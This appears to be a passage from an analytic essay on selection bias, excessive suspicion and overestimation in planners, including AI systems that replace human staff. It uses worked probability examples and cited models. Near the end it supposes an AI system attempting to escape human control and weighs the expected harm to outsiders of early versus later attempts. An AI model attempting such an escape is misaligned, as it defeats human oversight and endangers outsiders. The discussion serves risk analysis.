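Results from other people's decisions can also mislead. *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2017) explains overoptimism among investors who learn from projects that others carried out and overlook that somebody selected them. Suppose half of all possible plans are sound. A planner checks each plan for a sign that appears in 80 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of unsound ones, so a plan with the sign has an 80 percent chance of being sound. But the planner's records include only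 plans that a human officer had already approved, using a separate, equally reliable sign. Of the recorded plans that also had the planner's sign, 94 percent were sound. If the planner replaces the officer and relies on its own sign alone, it will expect 94 percent of the plans it approves to be sound, but only about 80 percent will be.

An AI system that took over from human staff might make this mistake, because its training data would come mostly from decisions that people had screened. It could correct for the screening if the records included what the officers had seen and which plans they had rejected, but in many organisations the records would lack this information.

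### Too much suspicion

A planner that knew all this might overcorrect. Suppose acting on a report gains 10 if the report is true and loses 20 if it is false. The planner should act if the chance of falsehood is below one in three. If the real chance is 10 percent, acting gains 7 on average. A planner that believes the chance is 40 percent expects to lose 2 by acting, so it ignores the report and misses that gain. If the planner instead believes the chance is 10 percent when it is really 40, it acts and loses 2 on average. Excessive suspicion is therefore the worse mistake in this example. If acting on a false report lost 100 instead of 20, the planner would be right to ignore the report even at a 10 percent chance of falsehood.

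Suspicion may also last longer than trust. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine 2018) models people who are learning about their own ability and try harder when they are more confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they learn a lot from trying hard, so they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average, but they end up overconfident if they believe that more effort exposes them more to chance. The later journal version (Lemoine 2025) again finds that the direction of the error depends on how predictable the consequences of effort are.

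A planner's trust in other people might follow a similar pattern, though the model doesn't cover that case. If the planner can see clearly how its assigned tasks turn out, it will soon find out whom it has overrated, while the hot stove effect preserves its doubts about the rest. If the results depend mostly on luck, or on what an opponent chooses to reveal, its excessive trust may persist. The same planner could trust its favourites too much and be too suspicious of everyone else.

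An AI system could also apply its suspicion more consistently than people do. Some CIA officers took Nosenko for a false defector, but others disagreed, and the agency eventually cleared him. If every copy of a planner had the same unreasonably suspicious prior, perhaps none of them would argue for the defector.

### What overrated plans mean for other people

The people who carry out a plan are often the first to suffer from its flaws. When SOE overestimated its network in the Netherlands, the harm fell on the operatives it sent there rather than on the planners in London. A planner that counts only its own losses will expose operatives to risks they would refuse if they knew the true odds.

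Overestimation can also lead a planner to act too early. Suppose a planner reconsiders a plan every month and acts once the plan seems at least 80 percent likely to succeed. The true chance stays at 60 percent, but each month's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate has only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching 80 percent in any one month, but a 56 percent chance of reaching it at least once in three years.

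If the plan would harm other people, they may benefit from its failure. An AI system trying to escape human control, for example, might overrate its chances, fail and reveal its goal. But a failed attempt can also do harm, and a planner with accurate estimates might not have made the attempt.

Suppose success would do 100 units of harm to outsiders and failure would do 10. If the planner acts now, with a true 50 percent chance of success, the expected harm is 55. If it waits until its chance is 90 percent, the expected harm is 91. The early attempt is better for outsiders only if there was at least about a 60 percent chance that the planner would otherwise have made the later attempt. If failure would do 80 units of harm, because it damages a power grid or starts a conflict, that threshold rises to about 92 percent. Outsiders should therefore want the planner to overrate its plans only if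 they think it is determined to act and that failure would do little damage.

With several planners, one overestimate may be enough to cause harm. Suppose ten planners independently consider a plan whose true value to each is −1, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the plan worthwhile, but the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. If the ten are copies with identical errors, the chance that any of them acts stays at 16 percent, but if one acts, all ten do.
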